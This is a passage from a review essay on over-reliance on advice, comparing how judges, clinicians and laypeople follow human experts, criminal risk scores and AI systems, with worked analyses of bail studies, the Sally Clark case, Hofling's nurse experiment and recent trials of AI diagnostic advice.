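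Stevenson's own study, also from 2018, found a larger initial effect on a different measure. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. The two measures differ partly because a defendant who pays bail is also released. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of this gain had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". If judges had come to accept the recommendation out of habit, its influence should have grown over time.

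The same reform shows that a recommendation can have an effect beyond the information in the score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) isolates this effect by using the fact that judges already had the scores before 2011. A recommendation computed from a score that judges can already see should change nothing if advice works only by informing people. It could still change a good deal if judges worry about blame, because they can point to the recommendation when a released defendant commits a crime.

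Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the lenient recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. After the reform, decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% among the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk scores, because the reform also required judges to consider them. To estimate how often judges had already used the scores, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The jump in decisions at that boundary implied that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation alone in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

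Another test used defendants who faced minor charges and had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges could learn hardly anything new about these defendants from a score, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results fit the very high rate of overruling in Stevenson and Doleac's data. A judge who goes from setting no money bail in 20% of cases to setting none in 30% has become 50% more lenient but still overrules the default in 70% of cases. The results also fit the idea that judges use advice as protection against blame, as in the Canadian survey cited by Jovchevski and colleagues. But judges also learned state policy from the recommendation. Some may have become more lenient because they thought the state wanted fewer people in jail, and Albright's comparison can't easily separate this motive from fear of blame.

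*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges also invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who has already decided to detain someone may cite a high score that had no influence on the decision, and counting how often judges and scores agree would wrongly include this case as reliance.

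A judge may also overrule a score without examining the case carefully. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. An earlier version of Albright's paper found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges elsewhere and found that about 90% did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. In the checking model's terms, most of these judges corrected too few errors to make up for the right answers they overturned.

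### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Kentucky studies compare different periods or kinds of case. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead randomly assigned whether the judge would see a risk score, so researchers can directly measure how the judge decides without one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests.

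The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score that a fixed formula computes from nine factors, including the defendant's age and criminal record. It rates the defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half.

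The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without the comparison group, the 75.5% agreement would have looked like substantial reliance on the recommendation.

Here b is known, so the formula gives

J = (0.755 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699) ≈ 0.19

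The result is what one would expect if the judge followed the recommendation in about a fifth of cases and ignored it in the rest. Allowing for sampling error, J could be from about 0.06 to 0.32. The judge moved towards the recommendation whether it was harsh or lenient. Where the formula favoured cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where the formula favoured a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 89% after seeing it.

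These estimates assume that the recommendations affected only the cases in which the judge saw them. But the same judge decided cases with and without the score, and could have applied some of its logic to the unaided ones. That would raise the baseline and make the score look less influential than it was.

To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to work around missing data, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who received cash bail would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. Randomisation made this possible. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would commit no crime if released. If the judge grants signature bonds to 60 of those 75 without the score and to 62 with it, the score has reduced unnecessary cash bail from 15 defendants to 13. The real figure is unknown, but the reduction of two does not depend on it, as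 long as it is the same in both groups.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also estimated that following the formula in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge made alone, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it. The judge's frequent departures from the score are therefore poor evidence of under-reliance. But the analysis does not show that the judge was good at spotting the formula's mistakes. The results were much the same for cases where the formula recommended cash bail and cases where it did not.

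### How far the evidence on scores extends

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on risk scores in criminal courts. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and the review finds no sign of over-reliance.

The conclusion about modest effects rests largely on a few good studies, nearly all of them American. One of the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, by Viljoen and colleagues, pooled 22 observational studies and found that courts using risk tools had lower odds of locking people up, with an odds ratio of 0.63. For a court that would otherwise jail half of its defendants, that would mean jailing about 39%, which is hardly negligible. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Wisconsin trial deserves more weight. (Dyevre and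 Shahvaroughi report that judges in the trial who saw the score followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own data, 70% is the rate without the score.)

The claim about over-reliance goes further than the evidence. The trial found that the score left the overall error rate about the same. This could happen because the judge ignored the score, or because following it caused some errors and prevented others. Only an analysis of the cases in which the score changed the judge's decision could distinguish these explanations, and nobody can identify those cases individually, because the judge decided each case either with the score or without it.

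Catalonia's prisons are an exception to the finding that officials often override scores. Since 2009 they have used RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending as low, medium or high. The ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. Prison staff can change a rating, but the newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they did so in only about 3% of cases. Staff therefore agreed with the program about as often as Alabama's judges agreed with human examiners.

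The RisCanvi figure doesn't show how much of the agreement is deference, because there is no baseline for what officials would decide without the program. Some genuine agreement is to be expected, since staff fill in the questionnaire that the program uses to compute the rating, and some items call for judgement, such as whether a prisoner is impulsive. An official who considers a prisoner dangerous can express that view in the answers and has less need to change the result. Agudo and colleagues later used simulated trials to examine how seeing a program's verdict affects human decisions in such systems.

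### Why examiners meet with more agreement

The contrast between Alabama's examiners and Wisconsin's scores is largest when measured by J, which is at least 0.9 for the examiners and about 0.2 for the score. This may be partly because the examiners and the score differ in what they add to the information the judge already has.

| Ruling | Adviser | Agreement | What the adviser adds |
|---|---|---|---|
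| Competence, Alabama | one examiner | 99.7% | a clinical examination of the defendant |
| Sanity, Hawaii | majority of three examiners | 91% | clinical examinations of the defendant |
| Bail, Wisconsin | risk score and recommendation | 75.5% | a calculation from age and criminal record |
| Bail, Kentucky | risk score and lenient default | about 33% for the median judge | a calculation from the record, plus a policy |
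| Risk level, Catalan prisons | RisCanvi | about 97% | a calculation from the staff's own answers |

Unlike the judge, an examiner has usually spent time with the defendant and knows how to recognise a psychotic disorder. A bail score combines facts that are mostly in the judge's file, and the judge can also see things that the formula leaves out, such as the details of the alleged offence. So Grundmann's argument that an expert's opinion replaces a layperson's evidence applies fairly well to the examiner but badly to the score. A judge who was equally suspicious of human examiners and machines could therefore still follow the examiners far more often.

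Examiners also give reasons, and lawyers can question them. This is an advantage when someone uses it, but lawyers seldom dispute competence reports, and Alabama's judges accepted reports that lacked required information. Knowing that an examiner can be questioned may reassure judges even when nobody does it.

Fear of blame probably matters more. Wrongly finding a defendant incompetent usually leads to some months of treatment and a delayed trial, but if a judge releases someone who then kills a person, newspapers may name the judge. Kentucky's default recommendation was to take that risk, and judges mostly declined. In Hawaii, judges were most willing to overrule human examiners who advised releasing patients from hospital. The pattern in both places looks more like resistance to advice to release people than resistance to machines.

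The Wisconsin results fit this explanation less well. When the formula and the judge disagreed, the formula was usually harsher. In cases decided without seeing the formula's recommendation, the judge granted a signature bond where the formula recommended cash bail in 20.7% of cases, and imposed cash bail where it recommended a signature bond in 9.4%. Fear of blame alone should have pushed the judge towards the harsher option. Perhaps the judge had a better idea of who was dangerous, which would fit the formula's poor performance on its own.

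A better comparison would look at human and machine advice on the same kind of ruling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a 1975 bail study by Ebbesen and Konecni that partly provides one. The judges claimed to weigh many factors, including the charges, criminal history and local ties, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If so, judges can defer heavily to a person at a bail hearing, and the nature of the decision can't fully explain why they resist risk scores. But a prosecutor is a party to the case, not a neutral expert, and a judge who departs from the prosecutor's advice takes all the blame if things go wrong. The study also has no baseline of decisions made without a recommendation, so judges and prosecutors may have been responding to the same facts.

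The records give strong evidence that judges let a lone examiner decide competence, and good evidence that a bail score changed relatively few decisions in one Wisconsin county. They give much weaker evidence about whether it matters that the adviser is human, because no court has randomly varied whether the same opinion comes from a psychologist or a program.

### Two failures of checking

Unlike agreement rates, individual cases can show how unchecked advice gets into a judgment, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more with advice from people or from machines.

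The best-known case involving a human expert is that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whom a jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden unexplained deaths of infants) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had taken an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for a single death and multiplied it by itself:

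1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

This calculation is valid only if the first death makes a second no more likely, but brothers share genes and a home. If the chance of a second cot death after a first were 1 in 100, for example, the combined figure would be about 1 in 850,000. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. It is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two of her infants, so the jury needed to know which explanation was more likely.

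The defence had challenged the figure, but the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 2000. The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the figure the following year. In 2003 the court quashed the convictions, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results that pointed to a possible natural cause for one of the deaths.

Meadow was an expert on children's illnesses, not statistics, so even Grundmann, who defends strong deference to experts, would not have required the jurors to give up their own reasoning about the number. It is plausible that they accepted the number and convicted Clark because of it, but nobody can confirm this. They also heard medical evidence, the judge warned them against convicting on statistics, and English juries do not explain their verdicts. The case does show that an expert can present a basic error to a court and that an appeal can fail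 to correct it.

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Neals's opinion, in a shareholder lawsuit, contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT to prepare Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft Wingate's order. Both said their offices had issued the orders before doing their usual checks.

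The judges accepted drafts from human assistants, who had accepted text from an AI system. Because the judges had not knowingly taken advice from a program, this is only superficially the machine counterpart of the Clark case. Their part in the failure would have been the same if a careless intern had written the text instead of the AI.

The errors came to light within weeks because any lawyer can look up a quotation. Clark spent more than three years in prison, partly because the flaw in Meadow's figure was harder for a court to recognise. If a psychologist wrongly calls a defendant competent and no second examiner sees the defendant, there may be nothing to check the opinion against. Known failures therefore over-represent mistakes that outsiders can check, so counting scandals involving experts and AI systems would mostly show how easy each kind of mistake is to discover.

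## Experiments in which a single adviser, human or machine, is wrong

Court files record only the advice that judges received. In an experiment, researchers can make some of the advice wrong and count how many people follow it. Most of these experiments have only one type of adviser, usually a doctor in the older ones and a program in nearly all the recent ones.

### A doctor's order to a nurse

In the 1960s Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephoned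 order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the nurses went to give the drug, which was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

No nurse would have given this patient Astroten without the call, so the unaided baseline is practically zero and the order accounts for all 21 cases. Few experiments on advice isolate the effect so clearly. It is less clear what the figure measures, because an order does not leave the decision to the person who receives it. The nurses said in interviews that doctors became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused, so a nurse could have thought the order wrong and followed it to avoid trouble. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone, so breaking the rule against telephone orders was routine and probably didn't strike them as a warning.

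About half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. This is close to the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between weak and strong automation bias, except that the adviser was a person. Only the nurses who overlooked the label accepted the order uncritically in the strict sense. (Some of them may have found it easier to admit to an oversight than to knowingly giving an overdose.)

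Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This was not a controlled comparison with the 22 nurses, because most of this group were students and none of them were on the phone with an impatient doctor. The difference is still a reason to be wary of professionals' predictions about how carefully they would check.

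In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with 18 nurses and three changes. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the overdose. The samples are small, so the margins of error are wide (roughly 77–100% for Hofling's nurses and 1–35% for Rank and Jacobson's), but chance can't explain a gap this large.

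Because all three changes came at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered. In the checking model, a nurse who knows Valium is more likely to recognise an overdose, which raises d, and having a colleague nearby makes checking easier, which lowers c. The familiar name should have had the opposite effect, since it gave the nurses more reason to believe the order. So knowing the drug and having colleagues nearby are the likelier explanations, though nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the decade between the two experiments.

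A more recent simulation, *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), produced a figure in between. In it, 48 hospital teams treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect order. According to Simply Psychology, exactly half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged each other poorly, but the researchers did not assign these differences, so they may not be causes.

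In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2022), Violato and colleagues put 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students in a room with an actor who played a senior anaesthetist and repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Twenty-one students never directly challenged him, but this does not show that they accepted his decisions, since some may have been quite sure he was wrong.

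A suggested diagnosis is closer to advice, since nobody has to obey it. In experiments from the early 2000s, Vicki LeBlanc, Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks showed medical trainees photographs of patients with visible signs of disease, together with a tentative diagnosis that was either correct or plausible but wrong. A wrong suggestion made the trainees less accurate and led them to report more signs of the wrong disease. Looking at the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee an independent view of it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before opening the X-ray may see a shadow that they would otherwise have dismissed. The experiments did not vary who made the suggestion, so they can't show whether a senior colleague's name would have strengthened the effect.

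### Early experiments with medical software

The first studies of wrong advice from medical software used tools much simpler than chatbots. In 2017 David Lyell and colleagues gave medical students simulated prescribing tasks with a program that warned of dangerous prescriptions. When the program failed to warn, the students missed more dangers than they did without it. They also obeyed false warnings and avoided safe drugs. These are the errors of omission and commission that Skitka had found in simulated flight tasks.

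In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram had a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

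Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment the same year, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Predictions from a deliberately biased program lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

The 60-point drop among Dratsch's junior radiologists is not directly comparable with Jabbour's 11-point drop because the studies used different baselines. Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared it with right advice. The 60-point gap therefore combines the harm of a bad suggestion with the benefit of a good one. For example, if a junior radiologist would have graded half of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions would add 30 points and wrong ones would subtract 30.

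*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits. This evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who know how chatbots fail resist the chatbots' errors. The randomised trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references.

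Half of the doctors received the program's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% with flawed ones.

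These averages understate the effect of each bad recommendation, because the second group also received correct recommendations for three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the gap among those who consulted it would have been about 28/0.7 = 40 points.

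Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design can't fully support this because the trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT. If doctors in such a group would have scored 79%, correct advice raised scores by about six points and flawed advice lowered them by about as much. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the doctors who received it only missed out on useful help. The second possibility seems unlikely when the advice contained plausible errors in half of the cases, but the trial doesn't exclude it.

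The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, since every doctor had taken it. But even after 20 hours of training, doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, though they were free to ignore the program.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) includes the comparison that the trial in Pakistan lacks. Doctors held simulated consultations with or without an AI's diagnostic suggestions on display. The program ran in the background during the unassisted consultations, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. Its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations and 47 of the 120 unassisted ones.

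When the program displayed its wrong suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Without the display, doctors still made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). Most of the matches that look like over-reliance would therefore have occurred anyway, perhaps because the same symptoms led both the program and the doctors to the wrong diagnosis. The remaining difference of about 16 points implies that the display misled about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided the error. But the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the data are compatible with both no effect and a much larger one.

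### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which doctors could learn from their own patients that the AI was wrong. A doctor who follows one wrong diagnosis in an experiment usually never learns the outcome. The final samples, recruited online, were 105 physicians in the first experiment and 118 in the second. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An "AI agent" had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

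The labels were meaningless because both groups of patients responded identically to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

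| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: drug works | lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: drug useless | highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: drug useless | lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians rated the drug almost exactly right for the "lowly sensitive" patients and overrated it for the others. But the "lowly sensitive" patients were harmed more. The average physician left about 13 of these 30 patients untreated, which meant between six and seven fewer recoveries. The same calculation gives fewer than two lost recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients.

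By following the labels, physicians also created evidence that seemed to confirm them. With 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients treated, about 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% = 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the "lowly sensitive" patients. A physician who noticed only which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' treated and untreated patients separately, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

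This trap can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, both groups of patients recovered equally often whatever the physicians did, yet the physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" patients.

The label caused that 20-point difference, but the high ratings overall are a separate mistake. The physicians rated a useless drug 47 even for patients on whom the AI predicted it would work poorly, so they can't have been deferring to the AI there. Psychologists call this mistake an illusion of causality. It tends to appear when many patients recover on their own, because people credit the treatment for those recoveries.

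Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference was reasonable. The disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no knowledge of it to check the labels against, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and they probably assumed that it had. In practice, a doctor would also know the patient's history and other illnesses. These points excuse the early decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the labels.

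In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how much they followed the labels. In an earlier experiment by the same team, published in 2025, members of the public made the same mistakes with patient labels that the researchers did not explicitly attribute to an AI. So people may follow a classification because they have been given one, whatever its source. But the two experiments differed in their participants as well as in how the labels were presented, and no group of physicians received the same classification from a senior colleague.

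### Accepting half of the wrong recommendations

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave health workers even more reason to be suspicious of the AI. Their 68 participants, 59 nurses and nine physicians, each judged 21 short cases that came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost ten points for their decision.

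Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The 112 rejections include some cases in which time ran out before the participant answered. Counting only recorded answers, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

The participants accepted 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, so they weren't accepting them at random. They made the right choice in 66% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right in only 48%, because the AI was so inaccurate. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Some participants presumably accepted recommendations they doubted, though the averages don't show whether acceptance and doubt occurred in the same cases.

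The checking model gives a sense of how good this scrutiny was. Treating a rejection as a correction, d is 0.5 and f is 0.165, so with free checking it pays to examine the advice if the adviser's accuracy is below

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.165) ≈ 75%

If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same participants would have made more correct decisions by accepting all of its advice. But they would probably have rejected less of it, since they would have learned from feedback that the AI was usually right.

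The experiment lacks an unaided baseline, so some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have reached themselves. Choudhury and colleagues call it a pilot and warn that the results do not establish clinical effects. The company that recruited the participants did not verify their professional licences. Most of the participants were nurses, who contribute to assessment and triage but do not usually make the final diagnosis, so the task was outside their normal role.

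Specialists in their own field can behave quite differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement in both cases. Dermatologists are trained to read skin images and see the same image as the program. Under the checking model, looking for oneself is most worthwhile in this situation. However, expertise alone does not always protect against wrong advice. Dratsch's experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions, as did subgroups of radiologists in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

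Clinicians can also ignore advice that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. An experiment that supplies only wrong advice can't reveal this failure, because every rejection looks like good judgement.

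In real decisions, people can also do more than accept or reject advice. According to Choudhury and colleagues, Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive-care clinicians often followed only part of an AI's treatment advice, or waited before acting.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require people to give an answer, but outside the laboratory they can often decline to judge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how often people decline when an AI is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step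 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

These two experiments had no penalty for wrong answers, so participants may have seen no risk in taking the AI's answer. In the other three, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. The last experiment also displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as search engines now display AI summaries. Its results are below, with the share of wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

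| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| no AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Over the six questions, participants with money at stake stood to lose about four cents each without the AI and about 39 cents with it. Having money at stake made participants somewhat more willing to disregard the AI, and in the earlier experiments they also consulted it less often. It raised their willingness to decline only slightly, with or without the AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect.

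The AI also made participants less accurate. Across the experiments, those with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Since the advice was almost never right, it must have led them to give wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions they would otherwise have got right. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because it is measured against how people did without the AI.

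When a correct answer gains ten cents and a wrong one loses ten cents, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI and money at stake rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense by their own estimate and was not simply carelessness about money. But they were right on only 17% of the questions. They had overestimated the AI's accuracy, for which nobody had given them a figure. Expecting a language model to answer correctly is not foolish in general, since newer models often got most of the questions right when Marcoccia and colleagues tested them.

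The researchers observed participants' reliance on the AI but did not record whether they looked anything up elsewhere. They also can't say whether people would abandon "I don't know" as readily for an AI that is usually right, or for a confident friend. They contrast their results with older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But in much of that research people had already made their own numerical estimates, whereas someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is has no first answer to defend.

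An adviser can also influence decisions in which no answer is wrong, and an experiment could measure this influence. Suppose that analysts work with an AI agent on judgement calls between two equally good options, that the agent favours one at random, and that the analysts choose that option 80% of the time.

The random assignment provides a baseline without a second group. If the agent is equally likely to lean either way, analysts who ignore it will agree with it half of the time, whatever their own preferences. The formula for separating influence from coincidence then gives

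J = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

So the agent would in effect settle 60% of the decisions. This would not be over-reliance, because no decision could be wrong, and accepting a suggestion when the options are equally good may be a sensible way to save time.

### Why the human and machine results can't be compared directly

It is tempting to set the rates from these experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Adviser | Followed the wrong advice | Same error without it |
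|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling | unknown doctor on the telephone | 21 of 22 nurses (95%) | practically none |
| Rank and Jacobson | caller using a known doctor's name | 2 of 18 nurses (11%) | practically none |
| Delaloye and colleagues | actor playing a senior physician | 24 of 48 teams (50%) | unknown |
| Choudhury and colleagues | AI, wrong in 11 of 21 cases | 374 of 748 recommendations (50%) | unknown |
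| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | AI, wrong in about a third of cases | 29 of 51 consultations (57%) | 40% |

By coincidence, the resuscitation teams and the nurses in the AI pilot both followed wrong advice half of the time, in very different situations. The teams received one order, in front of colleagues, with a simulated infant close to death, while the nurses judged 21 written cases alone at a computer, for points. Refusing the order meant defying a senior physician in person, whereas a nurse could reject the AI's advice with one click and without offending anyone.

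The advisers' error rates also differed. A nurse in the 1960s had presumably seen hundreds of doctors' orders, nearly all of them sound, so p was very high before Dr Smith called. The AI in the pilot was wrong more often than it was right, and participants learned this as they went along. Accepting half of that AI's wrong recommendations is arguably worse than following a single bad order from a profession with a good record. But Hofling's nurses only had to read the label to see that the dose was too high, while participants in the pilot had to know some medicine to spot the AI's errors.

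Hofling's nurses believed that the patient was real and didn't know that anyone was watching. The doctors in the AI experiments knew that they were in a study. This might have made them more careful, because researchers would score their answers, or less careful, because they knew that no patient could come to harm. Hospitals have also changed since the 1960s, and electronic prescribing and pharmacists' checks would now stop many of the overdoses that a nurse might once have given on a doctor's spoken order.

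Even without these differences, researchers could get nearly any rate of over-reliance on a human or a machine by choosing more or less obvious errors. Almost everyone would reject an AI's diagnosis of pregnancy in an elderly man but accept one that confused two diseases with nearly identical symptoms. Hofling's experiment and Rank and Jacobson's both used doctors' orders to nurses, yet the rate was 95% in the first and 11% in the second.

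## Experiments that give laypeople the same advice under a human or an AI label

Source-label experiments compare human and machine advisers directly, because only the stated source of the advice differs. Most participants have been laypeople, often recruited online. The results depend on who the human adviser was, which is why they can look contradictory. People usually follow an algorithm more than other laypeople. Algorithms have no clear advantage over human experts, and in some experiments the expert has more influence.

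### Other laypeople and crowds

Logg, Minson and Moore introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, after finding the effect in their experiments. Earlier work, especially by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, had stressed algorithm aversion.

Bogert and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a crowd of 5,000 in their three photograph-counting experiments, with 1,500 participants in total. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by 0.108 (95% confidence interval 0.058 to 0.158).

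If a participant first guesses 100 and then receives the advice "200", the label changes the final answer by 0.108 times the gap of 100, or about 11 people. If this participant gave the crowd's advice a weight of 0.4, the final answer would be 140 after the crowd's advice and about 151 after the algorithm's. On difficult photographs the label added a further 0.036, which makes the difference about 14 people.

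In the second experiment, each participant received advice under both labels. The average difference fell to 0.069, and nearly all of it came from the difficult photographs. The label made no significant difference on easy ones. This is roughly what we would expect if participants thought an algorithm counted better than they did but saw no need for help with a photograph of a dozen people.

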